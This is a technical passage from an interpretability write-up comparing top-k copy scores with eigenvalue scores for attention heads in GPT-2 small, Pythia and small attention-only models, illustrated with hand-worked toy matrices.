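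All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These scores are a little less precise than the 1,000 samples suggest, because the list has only 100 names and each appears about ten times. The repeats aren't identical, since the first layer's attention heads have already added some context to the stream, but they are probably close. For estimating how a name mover would treat names outside the list, the effective sample size is therefore nearer 100 than 1,000. The standard error of a 95% score would then be about 2 percentage points instead of 0.7, still far smaller than the gap to the average head.

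The score also does not measure how strongly a head writes. Shrinking a head's OV matrix by a factor of a thousand would leave the ranking essentially unchanged, although the head would then have almost no effect on the model's predictions. Path patching had already shown that the name movers' effect was large.

### Negating the OV matrix

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 need a different version of the test. If a head strongly lowers the logit of the name it attends to, that name lands near the bottom of the ranking and the copy score is close to zero. But a head that has nothing to do with names would also get a score near zero. To separate the two cases, Wang and colleagues multiplied the OV matrix by −1 before running the test. This reverses the ranking, apart from the effect of a small constant in the final normalisation, so a success now means that the name had one of the five lowest logits before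 the sign change.

The negative heads scored 98% on this version, compared with 12% for an average head. They suppress names about as reliably as the name movers promote them. The eigenvalue score doesn't need a second version, because negating $M$ reverses the score's sign.

An average head puts the attended name among the five highest of 50,257 logits less than 20% of the time, and among the five lowest 12% of the time. A token can hardly be in both groups, so if the two averages cover the same heads, an average head puts the name in neither group more than 68% of the time.

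### Attention and logits on the task itself

The copy score tests a head on an input it never receives in practice. Head 9.9 reads the residual stream at the position of "Mary" after nine layers have added to it, but the test uses the stream after only the first layer. Wang and colleagues therefore also examined what the heads write when the model runs normally.

Over 500 samples, a head's attention weight on a name in a sentence had a correlation above 0.81 with the dot product of the head's actual output and that name's unembedding vector. This dot product is the head's contribution to the name's logit, up to the scaling of the final normalisation.

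Some correlation should appear in any head that copies. The head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its contribution to the logit of "Mary" is

$$A_{\text{Mary}} \cdot s_{\text{Mary}} + (\text{contributions from other positions}),$$

where $A_{\text{Mary}}$ is the attention weight on "Mary" and $s_{\text{Mary}}$ is the self-logit computed from the stream as it really is at that point. If $s$ is positive and similar for every name, and the other positions contribute little, the points fall near a rising straight line. A correlation of 0.81 means that a straight line accounts for about two thirds of the variance. For the negative heads the line slopes downwards.

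This check confirms that the heads still copy names from the residual stream they actually read, which the copy score alone doesn't establish. Each point involves only one name's logit, so the check doesn't show that "Mary" gains more than other tokens do. The copy score provides that comparison by ranking the name against the entire vocabulary.

Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments changes where the name movers attend while the model is running, which neither check does. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The researchers replaced these four heads' outputs with outputs from a sentence in which the two people had swapped roles. The name movers then attended to "John" and copied it. The average gap went from 3.55 in favour of the right name to 3.16 in favour of the wrong one. This is good evidence that the name movers copy whichever name they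 attend to and don't separately decide whether it is correct.

### What counts as a high score

If a head's ranking had nothing to do with the token it read, the chance of finding that token in the top five would be 5 in 50,257, or about 0.01%. A head with random weights would also score this on average over the vocabulary, since it would write in a random direction whatever it attended to.

Trained heads average 12% on the negated test, which is about 1,200 times chance, and their average on the ordinary test could be as much as 2,000 times chance.

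One reason is that names resemble each other. Suppose a head responds to any name by ranking all 100 names on the list above every other token, in an order unrelated to the input name. It would score 5%, or 500 times chance, without carrying any information about that name.

GPT-2's embedding also makes recovery easy. According to the discussion of *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, unembedding a token's raw embedding in GPT-2 almost always returns the same token as the top output. A head that only passes on part of what it reads therefore gives the attended token an advantage. In GPT-Neo, a model of similar size, the same operation always returns whichever token has the longest vector, so even a head that passed on its input perfectly might fail the test.

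The average head is a fairer baseline than chance because it shares all these advantages. It reads the same names through the same embedding, and its output goes through the same normalisation and unembedding. A score of 5% would be far above chance, but below the average for the negated test and probably unremarkable on the ordinary one.

It is still hard to tell from an average how unusual 95% is. If all 144 heads are included, an average just under 20% could mean that as many as 30 heads score above 95% and the rest almost zero, or that every head except the name movers scores below 25%. Distinguishing these cases would require the full list of scores. The average also includes any other copying heads in the model, so it is not a baseline for heads that don't copy.

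### What k permits

The top-$k$ count that Elhage and colleagues had suggested a year earlier used random tokens instead of names. They accepted a token anywhere in the top $k$ because vocabularies contain near-duplicates. In the example sentence the name is the token " Mary", with a leading space, and GPT-2 has a separate token for "Mary" without one. A head that raises the logit of one will usually raise the logit of the other. With $k = 1$, a head would fail the test whenever the spaceless version ranked slightly higher, even though the head had copied the name.

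GPT-2 treats such variants as related. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a study of how the model suppresses copying, found that suppression extends to tokens that differ from the attended one in capitalisation, tense, number or a leading space. The effect was stronger than the similarity of the tokens' embeddings would predict.

A variant may outrank the tested token, but the tested token must still appear in the top k. A head that read " Mary" and promoted only "Mary" would fail, and so would a head that read " Ralph" and promoted only "alph".

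The test also does not check which tokens fill the other places. " Mary" in fifth place counts as a success whether the four tokens above it are different spellings of "Mary" or four other people's names. Four other names would make the result much weaker evidence of copying, and if one of them were "John", the head would be pushing the model towards the wrong answer in the example sentence. Reporting the score at $k = 1$ as well as $k = 5$ would help to show how much of it depends on counting tokens ranked below first.

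A larger $k$ makes this problem worse. For the imaginary head that raises all 100 names in an unrelated order, the score is 1% at $k = 1$, 5% at $k = 5$ and 20% at $k = 20$. The chance rate over the whole vocabulary stays below 0.04% at all three values, so comparing the score with it doesn't reveal the problem. To test whether a head copies individual names, $k$ has to be small compared with the number of names, and $k = 5$ for 100 names seems reasonable.

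### A check on heads already found

Wang and colleagues identified the name mover heads by path patching and used attention patterns to work out what they might do. They then used the copy score to test a specific prediction about three of them, which it confirmed. For this purpose a result above 95% is convincing, even without knowing how many other heads would pass. Someone who scores every head in a model and labels the high ones "name movers" would need to know how often heads that don't play this role also score high.

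The copy score assumes full attention on the tested name, so it can't distinguish a head that copies the right name from one that copies the wrong name. The eight heads that Wang and colleagues call backup name movers include both kinds. When the researchers disabled all three name movers at once, the gap between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Four of these backups behave much like the name movers, though they normally contribute little. Two more attend equally to both people and copy both names. Another attends mostly to the subject and copies that name, which is the wrong answer on this task.

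The test also covered only names, so a head that copies every token and a head that copies only names could both score above 95%. Elhage and colleagues' version, which draws tokens at random, would separate them. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, where the correct prediction in the second half is always the token that came next the first time. Most of the name movers and backup name movers contributed towards the correct token, and the negative heads contributed against it. This is some indirect evidence that their copying isn't limited to names, although it doesn't measure what share of the vocabulary they would recover.

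The same procedure can test for outputs other than the attended token. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) score heads on whether their OV matrices output the *next* member of a sequence, such as the numbers or the months, when given one member. Unlike the copying test, this one requires a list of correct answers.

Later work on name movers used a much lower threshold for the copy score. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked heads through the training of the Pythia models, which are open models released with many intermediate versions. They used the same top-five test on names but required a score above only 10%. They concede that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that applying theirs consistently makes different stages of training comparable. One head in the 160-million-parameter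 model became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion.

In GPT-2 small, a 10% threshold might not exclude even an average head. The average in Pythia could well be lower, but passing the threshold alone would still be weak evidence of copying. Tigges and colleagues also required path patching to show that a head affected the gap between the two names, and this condition probably accounted for most of the exclusions.

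## Small matrices on which the two scores disagree

A head can have a perfect eigenvalue score but fail the top-k test for most tokens, or have a negative eigenvalue score but pass the test for every token. Five matrices that can be worked out by hand show how this happens. Their columns are source tokens, as before, and the recovery score ranks the entries of each column directly, without an MLP layer or normalisation. Centring means subtracting each column's mean from its entries, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

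| Matrix | Eigenvalue score | Score after centring | Top-k recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, one always favoured | 1 | 1 | 50% (k = 1) |
| Identity minus twice the all-ones matrix | −0.43 | 1 | 100% (k = 1) |
| Two names copied, four other tokens suppressed | −0.33 | −0.38 | 100% of names (k = 1) |
| Two categories of 500 tokens | 1 | 1 | about 1% (k = 5) |
| Three tokens in a cycle | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0% (k = 1), 100% (k = 2) |

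### A head that always favours the same token

Elhage and colleagues warned that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logit of an attended token. Two tokens are enough to show it:

| | attend to "cat" | attend to "the" |
|---|---|---|
| change in logit of "cat" | −1 | −3 |
| change in logit of "the" | 2 | 4 |

The trace is 3 and the determinant is $(-1)(4) - (-3)(2) = 2$, so the eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 3\lambda + 2 = 0$ and are 1 and 2. The eigenvalue score is therefore 3/3 = 1. But attending to "cat" lowers "cat" and raises "the". Only the column for "the" has its largest entry on the diagonal, so top-1 recovery is 50%.

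The eigenvectors are (3, −2), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 2. They point in nearly the same direction, about 11 degrees apart, so writing "cat" in terms of them takes large amounts that mostly cancel:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\-2\end{pmatrix} - 2\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix leaves the first vector unchanged and doubles the second, so their second entries no longer cancel. The result is (3, −2) − 4(1, −1) = (−1, 2), the "cat" column of the table.

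This head copies in the sense that moving all its attention from "the" to "cat" raises the logit of "cat" by 2 and lowers that of "the" by 2. But it also strongly favors "the" wherever it attends, so attending to "cat" still multiplies the odds of "the" over "cat" by about 20.

The eigenvalue score depends on the average self-logit, which is positive here (1.5) because the 4 outweighs the −1. The recovery score counts successes, so a token that copies very strongly cannot make up for one that fails. With a full vocabulary, the gap between the scores can be very large. Suppose a head raises the logit of "the" by 2 when it attends to "the" and by 1 when it attends to any other token, and changes no other logit. Its matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue, 2, so its eigenvalue score is 1, both before and after centring. Its top-1 recovery is only one token in 50,257.

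That matrix has rank 1, so it has at most one non-zero eigenvalue. Its score can only be 1 or −1, or undefined if all its eigenvalues are zero. A random rank-1 matrix would score 1 half the time, so a score of 1 is much weaker evidence of copying for a head that uses one direction than for a head that uses all 64.

### What centring does to the eigenvalues

The opposite disagreement needs three tokens, say the names "Ann", "Bob" and "Cal". Take the identity matrix and subtract 2 from every entry:

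$$M = I - 2J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 & -2 \\ -2 & -1 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $J$ is the matrix of ones. Attending to "Ann" lowers "Ann" by 1 and the other two names by 2. "Ann" therefore gains 1 on each of them, and becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to either. Each name has the highest entry in its own column, so top-1 recovery is 100%.

$M$ maps the mixture (1, −1, 0), which is "Ann" minus "Bob", to itself. It also maps (0, 1, −1) to itself, so two of its eigenvalues are 1. It maps the equal mixture (1, 1, 1) to −5 times itself, so the third is −5. The eigenvalues sum to −3 and their absolute values sum to 7, so the eigenvalue score is −3/7, or about −0.43.

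The eigenvalue −5 corresponds to an equal change in all three logits, which doesn't affect the softmax output. Subtracting each column's mean, −5/3, leaves 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. The centred matrix has eigenvalues 1, 1 and 0, so its eigenvalue score is 1.

For any $n \times n$ matrix, centring is multiplication on the left by $C = I - J/n$. The new numerator of the score is

$$\operatorname{tr}(CM) = \operatorname{tr}(M) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s,t} M_{st},$$

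the sum of the self-logits minus the sum of the column means. It is positive when tokens raise their own logits by more, on average, than they raise logits in general. For the three names, it is −3 + 5 = 2.

If all the columns have the same sum $s$, then $s$ is an eigenvalue of $M$, and centring replaces it with 0 and leaves the other eigenvalues unchanged. To see why, let $v$ be an eigenvector with a different eigenvalue $\lambda$. The entries of $Mv$ add up to $s$ times the sum of the entries of $v$, but also to $\lambda$ times that sum, so the sum must be zero. $Mv$ then has a mean of zero, so centring leaves it unchanged. In the "cat" and "the" matrix, both columns sum to 1, so centring changes the eigenvalues from 1 and 2 to 0 and 2. If the column sums differ, centring can change several eigenvalues.

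There is a strong case for always centring $M$ before computing an eigenvalue score. Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding shifts all the logits equally, so the model's predictions don't change. It also adds a constant to each column of $M$, with a different constant for each column. Unless these constants sum to zero, a large enough vector makes one eigenvalue dominate the others and pushes the score as close as desired to 1 or −1. An uncentred score can therefore change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Centring is easy, because subtracting the average unembedding vector from every token's unembedding centres $M$ without requiring $M$ to be written out.

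Centring doesn't affect recovery, because it preserves the order within each column, but it can change the signs of the self-logits. Here all three names lower their own logits, yet the head promotes whichever name it attends to, because it lowers the other two further. Reversing every sign gives a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere, which scores +0.43 even though attending to a name leaves it below the other two. *Copy Suppression* (2023), which analyses negative head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, uses a better test for suppression, checking whether each diagonal entry is the most negative in its column.

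### Names on the list and tokens off it

Another example has six tokens and a head that changes only the attended token's logit. The head raises that logit by 1 for "Mary" and "John" and lowers it by 1 for each of four ordinary words. In each name's column, that name has 1 and every other token has 0, so a test on names alone gives 100% recovery. The matrix is diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are two 1s and four −1s. The eigenvalue score is therefore −2/6, or −1/3.

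Centring does not resolve the disagreement. The eigenvalues become 1, 1/3, 0 and −1 (with multiplicity three), and the eigenvalue score falls slightly, to −5/13. Both scores are correct for this head, which copies names and suppresses everything else. They differ because the eigenvalue score covers all the tokens, while top-k recovery covers only a chosen list.

In a real vocabulary, the list can be a tiny fraction of the tokens. If a head raised each of 100 names by 5, the names would contribute 500 to the trace. An average self-logit of −0.01 over GPT-2's other 50,157 tokens would contribute about −502 and make the uncentred score negative. A logit shift of 0.01 changes a token's odds by about 1%, too little to notice in the model's output. Conversely, a head that raises the four ordinary words by 1 and lowers the two names by 1 has a score of +1/3 but recovers no names.

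The choice of token list can also determine how a researcher labels a head. Elhelo and Geva test a head's weights against many relations, including name copying, each with its own list of input and output tokens. Earlier work on GPT-2 medium had found one set of heads that copies names in one task and another set that copies colours in a different task. Elhelo and Geva's test classified every head in both sets as a name-copying head. It also found many other relations in each of the three name movers and two negative heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small, so a high score on names doesn't rule out that a head mainly does something else.

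### Copying a category instead of a token

Suppose a vocabulary has 500 singular words and 500 plural words, and attending to any word raises every word of the same number by 1. In blocks of 500,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} J & 0 \\ 0 & J \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix maps an equal mixture of all the plural words to 500 times itself, and does the same to an equal mixture of the singular words. Every other eigenvalue is 0, so the eigenvalue score is 1. This time the matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvectors can be chosen to be orthogonal. Every self-logit is positive.

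But the head's output does not depend on which plural word it attends to. In each column, 500 tokens tie for first place. With ties broken at random, the attended token lands in the top five 5 times in 500, so recovery is 1%, against 0.5% for a random ranking of the 1,000 words. Centring changes the entries to 0.5 within a category and −0.5 across categories, and leaves a single non-zero eigenvalue, 500, which corresponds to the contrast between plural and singular.

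The recovery score depends only on the order of the logits, not on the gaps between them, so a change in the self-logits too small to matter can alter it completely. Adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry puts every word first in its own column, which raises recovery to 100%, although the attended word is only about 1% more likely than each of the other 499 words in its category. Subtracting 0.01 instead puts every word last in its category, so recovery is 0. The eigenvalue score stays at 1 in the first case and falls to 0.98 in the second.

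Heads of roughly this kind exist. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied how Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, makes verbs agree with their subjects. The head with the largest effect was in layer 13, and the main direction of variation in its output separated sentences with singular subjects from those with plural ones. They found this direction using English sentences. Adding it to the head's output in Spanish sentences changed the model's predicted verbs from singular to plural.

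In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction also carries grammatical number in Pythia-1B. They used pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which take "is" and "are". Replacing one head's output with its output from the other sentence moved the model's preference between the verbs 68% of the way to the opposite preference. Replacing only one of the 256 dimensions of that head's value output, which they found with a trained search, moved it 71% of the way. Replacing the other 255 together moved it very slightly in the wrong direction.

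It would be natural to expect a high eigenvalue score from a head like this, since Elhage and colleagues suggested plural words as an example of a set that raises its own logits. That isn't guaranteed. Agreement carries number from a noun to a verb, and those are different tokens:

| | attend to "key" | attend to "keys" | attend to "is" | attend to "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| change in logit of "key" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
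| change in logit of "keys" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| change in logit of "is" | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| change in logit of "are" | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The head reads only nouns and writes only verbs, so applying the matrix twice gives zero. All its eigenvalues are therefore 0, and the score is 0/0. If attending to "is" had the same effect as attending to "key", and "are" the same effect as "keys", the matrix would have one non-zero eigenvalue, 2, and the score would be 1. A head that attends only to subjects would behave the same with either matrix.

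Real agreement heads differ even more from this table. In both Gemma 2B and Pythia-1B, neurons after the head do much of the conversion from number signal to verb forms, which $M$ omits because it includes only the direct path to the logits. $M$ can also miss gender in GPT-2 small, for a different reason. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), heads 9.7 and 10.9 supply the correctly gendered pronoun while attending to "is", after earlier components have moved the gender there from the name. The column of $M$ for "is" is the same whether the sentence is about Mary or John, so neither score could show that these heads carry gender.

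A head can also promote a category of tokens without copying the token it attends to. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares English and Chinese models, distinguishes past-tense heads from copy heads. Suppose a head raises the logit of every past-tense verb by 1, whatever token it attends to. All the columns of its matrix are identical, and its only non-zero eigenvalue is the number of past-tense verbs in the vocabulary, so its eigenvalue score is 1 even though it isn't copying. Centring reduces that eigenvalue to 0.

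In larger models too, copying exact tokens can be separate from copying something more abstract. Feucht and colleagues measured how much each head contributes to repeating random tokens and how much it contributes to repeating whole multi-token names and words. The two measures were uncorrelated across a model's heads. So a low top-k score is weak evidence that a head copies nothing, and a high eigenvalue score doesn't establish what the head copies.

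### The next item in a sequence

The last matrix puts three tokens in a cycle. Attending to any of them raises it by 1, raises the next one by 2 and lowers the one before it by 3:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 & -3 \\ -3 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is circulant because each column is the previous one shifted down one place, with the bottom entry moving to the top. Its eigenvalues are $1 + 2\omega^j - 3\omega^{2j}$ for $j = 0, 1, 2$, where $\omega = e^{2\pi i/3}$, which gives 0 and $1.5 \pm 4.33i$. The two complex eigenvalues each have absolute value $\sqrt{21}$, or about 4.58, so the score is 3/9.17, or 0.33. Centring changes nothing because the columns already sum to zero.

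The attended token is always second in its column, so top-1 recovery is 0% and top-2 recovery is 100%. Neither figure alone describes the head well. The head mainly promotes the next token. Both non-zero eigenvalues have positive real parts, so the positive-eigenvalue score is 100%.

Complex eigenvalues like these occur in trained models. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* reports an OV matrix in which half the eigenvalues are real and positive and the other half are complex with negative real parts. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that promote the next item in a list, turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second", in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. A head qualifies as a successor head if, for more than half of the tested tokens, the next item gets a higher logit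 than any other item in the same list.

The head they studied most closely, in Pythia-1.4B, also has something like the −3. When it attends to one of the words from "first" to "tenth", it favours later words over earlier ones and over the attended word. If that held without exception, "first" would rank below nine other words and fail a top-five test, while "seventh" would rank below only three and could pass. On ordinary text, copying accounted for a negligible share of the cases in which this head contributed most to the correct prediction.

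The eigenvalue score is sensitive to whether a sequence of tokens forms a cycle, as days and months do, or has two ends, as most lists do. In a seven-token example, each token raises itself by 1 and the next by 2. If the seventh leads back to the first, the score is 0.47. Without that link, the matrix is triangular and every eigenvalue equals the diagonal entry, 1. The score therefore rises to 1, although six of the seven tokens still promote their successor more than themselves. Centring narrows the gap, giving 0.34 for the cycle and 0.49 for the list with two ends.

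### Scale

Multiplying $M$ by a positive number changes neither score, because the factor cancels in the eigenvalue score and preserves the order of the entries in every column. If the matrix for "Ann", "Bob" and "Cal" is multiplied by 0.001, attending to "Ann" multiplies the probability of "Ann" relative to "Bob" by only 1.001, compared with 2.7 before, but recovery is still 100% and the centred eigenvalue score is still 1. Neither score therefore measures how much a head matters. A second head with the opposite matrix at a thousandth of the size would have a centred score of −1 but cancel only a thousandth of the first head's effect.

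Scaling columns unequally can change the eigenvalue score without changing top-1 recovery. Multiplying only the "cat" column of the first matrix by 10 means that attending to "cat" changes the two logits by −10 and 20. The ranking in each column stays the same, so top-1 recovery stays at 50%. But the trace is now −6 and the determinant is 20, so the eigenvalues are about $-3 \pm 3.3i$ and the eigenvalue score drops from 1 to −0.67.

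## Scores read from the weights of trained models

Published eigenvalue scores come mostly from very small models, and published top-k recovery scores come mostly from GPT-2 small. The models with eigenvalue results differ in size and in which matrix the researchers scored:

| Model | Layers × heads | Eigenvalues per head | Matrix scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer attention-only model (2021) | 1 × 12 | 64 | $M$ |
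| Two-layer attention-only model (2021) | 2 × 12 | 64 | $M$ and a matching matrix |
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 64 | $W_{OV}$ and $M$ |
| Recurrence model (2024) | 3 × 8 | up to 64 | "OV circuit" |
| Name-identification model (2025) | 1 × 2 | 4 | $M$ |
| Character-level model (2026) | 6 × 4 | 64 | $M$ |

A random head's score varies more when the head has fewer eigenvalues. The score typically deviates from 0 by about 0.02 with 64 eigenvalues, but by nearly 0.4 with four.

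### Attention-only models with one and two layers

A one-layer attention-only model is the most favourable case for the eigenvalue score. Its heads read the unmodified embeddings, and only the unembedding comes after them. Elhage and colleagues also kept positions out of the residual stream by adding them only to the inputs of the query and key matrices. Apart from layer normalisation, $M$ therefore fully describes what a head does when it attends to a token.

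A histogram of the scores suggested that 10 of the 12 heads in this model were copying to a significant degree. This count agreed with a manual inspection of the largest entries of the matrices.

Such a high proportion makes sense for a one-layer model. Its heads cannot look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, because that takes two layers. The simplest remaining way to use the context is to predict that a token that has already appeared will appear again. The heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raise their logits. For example, if a text contains "lambda" and the current token is the "$\" that opens a LaTeX symbol, a head can attend to "lambda" and raise its logit.

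In the two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues scored a second matrix as well as $M$, to test their account of induction heads. A first-layer head that attends to the previous token writes information about that token into the stream. In a text with "Michael Jordan", the position of "Jordan" then also carries information about "Michael". When "Michael" comes up again, a second-layer head can find "Jordan" by matching its query against that information. The matrix for this match is

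$$S = W_E^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E ,$$

where $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ belongs to the first-layer head and the other head matrices belong to the second-layer head. Each row of $S$ stands for a current token and each column for the token just before the attended position. An entry is the amount that this pair adds to the attention score, before scaling. If the eigenvalues of $S$ are mostly positive, tokens on average match themselves, so "Michael" attends to whatever followed an earlier "Michael".

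Elhage and colleagues plotted each head's score for $S$ against its score for $M$. All the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both scores are high, as expected if they match a token and then copy its successor.

### Is the two-layer result circular?

Elhage and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They had first noticed these heads because they interacted strongly with the previous-token head. They measured that interaction by the Frobenius norm of $W_Q^{\top} W_K W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$, divided by the norms of its factors, and the same product appears in the middle of $S$. They answer that a product can be large without being positive, and that the selection did not require the heads' OV matrices to have positive eigenvalues either.

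The answer is right about $S$. Replacing $W_Q$ with $-W_Q$ reverses the sign of every eigenvalue of $S$ but leaves the norm unchanged, so choosing heads by the norm can't favour positive eigenvalues over negative ones.

The software error in Elhage and colleagues' Frobenius norms makes the objection somewhat stronger, though. The mistaken norm measured how far a head builds its query from the subspace that the previous-token head writes into, which is specifically what an induction head should do. The team had therefore selected for something closer to induction than they realised. But changing the sign of $W_Q$ leaves this norm unchanged too, so the error can't explain why the eigenvalues are positive.

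The statistic they meant to use might have distinguished the heads less clearly. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) computed it for another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer, in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. When they paired the strongest induction head with each of the two strongest previous-token heads, only one pair had a large value, and many unrelated pairs had fairly large ones.

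The score for $M$ is less convincing evidence. In the one-layer model, five in six heads copied, and none of them could be an induction head. If the second layer of the larger model had a similar proportion, five heads chosen at random would all be copying heads about 40% of the time. Induction heads would then need a positive score for $M$, but that score would do little to distinguish them from other heads. The score for $S$ is stronger evidence, and so is a test that uses neither eigenvalues nor norms. On random tokens repeated three times, the same heads attended to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

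### GPT-2 small scored two ways

TransformerLens computes two eigenvalue scores for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, one for $W_{OV}$ alone and one for $M$. Its guide plots both sets of scores and describes them as highly but not perfectly correlated. It singles out head 11.11, which isn't one of the three name movers, for its high $W_{OV}$ score. The guide also notes some "weird outlier heads" without explaining them.

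The two scores differ by a single matrix. The non-zero eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ are those of the 64 × 64 matrix $W_V W_O$, and the non-zero eigenvalues of $M$ are those of

$$W_V\, G\, W_O, \qquad G = W_E W_U .$$

$G$ is a $768 \times 768$ matrix and is the same for every head. If it were a positive multiple of the identity, the two scores would be equal. But it weights directions of the residual stream unequally, depending on how large the token vectors' components are along them.

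The numerator of the first score, the trace of $W_{OV}$, is the average of $x \cdot W_{OV}\,x$ over random inputs $x$ drawn equally from all directions of the residual stream. It measures how far the head's output agrees with its input, whatever the input represents. The numerator of the second, the trace of $M$, is the sum of $u_t \cdot W_{OV}\, e_t$ over the vocabulary, where $e_t$ and $u_t$ are the embedding and unembedding vectors of token $t$. It measures only how far the head maps each token's embedding toward that token's unembedding vector.

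This can make a large difference. Suppose the stream has only two directions, and a head copies the first and reverses the second:

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ are 1 and −1, so its score is 0. The tokens use the first direction much more than the second, so the non-zero eigenvalues of $M$ are 9 and −1, and the score of $M$ is 0.8. A head that reversed the first direction and copied the second would score 0 on $W_{OV}$ but −0.8 on $M$.

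Real models have a similar imbalance. Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings and unembeddings of models with wide residual streams were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. The score of $M$ largely ignores what a head does in the remaining dimensions, while the score of $W_{OV}$ counts it fully.

GPT-2's shared embedding matrix probably helps keep the two scores close. Apart from the folded layer normalisation, $W_U$ is the transpose of $W_E$, so $G$ is roughly a matrix times its own transpose, which can stretch or shrink directions but can't reverse any. For example, a head that read from a 64-dimensional subspace, wrote what it read back unchanged and ignored everything else would score 1 on both matrices. This isn't guaranteed in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

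Some of the outliers may be heads that handle information other than token identity. For instance, GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, and a head that passes on positions would gain positive eigenvalues in $W_{OV}$ with little effect on $M$. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

### Copying inside the residual stream

A head with a high $W_{OV}$ score may copy within the residual stream without copying to the logits. Suppose an earlier head has stored at "Jordan" that the previous token was "Michael", in directions that have little direct effect on the logits. A later head could copy that information unchanged to another position, for other heads to use, but its attention to "Jordan" would not raise the logit of either "Jordan" or "Michael".

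Yamagiwa and colleagues describe a possible head of this kind in GPT-2 small. They argue that head 4.7, which they write as L4H7, acts as an identity head. Their method compares the 64-dimensional subspaces that heads read from and write to. For two subspaces with principal angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{64}$ between them, the overlap is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i .$$

The overlap is 64 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random subspaces of GPT-2's residual stream overlap by about 5.3.

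By this measure, head 4.7's value matrix ranks first in the model as a destination for what earlier heads write, and its output matrix ranks first as a source for the keys of later heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that the head reads the residual stream at one position and writes the same information back there. They then checked its attention and found that each position attends mostly to itself. Several heads in the early layers do the same, head 0.3 most strongly.

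This evidence leaves open whether the head copies. Suppose a head attends only to its own position and multiplies whatever it reads from a subspace by a number $c$. If $P$ is the projection onto that subspace, the head changes the stream from $x$ to

$$x + c\,P x .$$

A head with $c = 1$ doubles that part of the stream, and a head with $c = -1$ erases it. The two heads would have the same attention pattern, and their overlaps would also match, because a subspace doesn't change when its vectors change sign. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some heads do erase parts of the stream.

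An eigenvalue score near 1 for $W_{OV}$ would support the claim that head 4.7 preserves what it reads, and a score near −1 would suggest that the head deletes it. TransformerLens already computes this score for every head, so the check would take very little work.

Even a score near 1 would not show what the head is for. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the residual stream carries information forward without any help, so a head that attends to its own position can only strengthen part of it. Copying to the logits is also unlikely to help, because raising the logit of the current token makes the model more likely to repeat that token immediately, which is rarely correct.

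### The recurrence model

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* measures an example of copying inside the residual stream. Its model receives a sequence of 40-dimensional vectors, each equal to a constant times the previous vector plus a fixed vector. The model has to predict the next vector without being given the constant or the fixed vector.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* studies a model in which most first-layer heads attend to the previous vector. It compares the numbers that go into these heads' OV matrices with the numbers that come out. The outputs are roughly 2.1 to 2.5 times the inputs, and a straight line explains 83% of their variance on average, compared with 60% for random input vectors. The heads therefore copy fairly well, and copy vectors that occur in the stream better than random ones.

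However, a plot of the same layer's combined OV matrices looks nothing like an identity matrix. The paper's explanation is that 84% of the output, measured by length, lies outside the space that the embedding uses. This is close to what chance would give. The stream has 128 dimensions and the embedding uses 40 of them, so a vector in a random direction would have about 83% of its length outside that space. If the outputs resemble the inputs so closely, a good part of the inputs must lie outside it as well, perhaps because of the position vectors.

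The first layer adds a multiple of the previous vector to the current one, which gives a rough estimate of the answer that tends to be too large. The negative copying heads in the last layer correct this estimate by subtraction. The paper computes these heads' negative scores for the "OV circuit", which can mean either $W_{OV}$ or $M$.

A copying score would mean much less for the middle layer. The paper describes an OV matrix in that layer as having low effective rank and suggests that it writes in a single direction, like a constant. A matrix with one dominant eigenvalue scores close to 1 or −1 whether or not it copies anything.

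### A two-head model that identifies names

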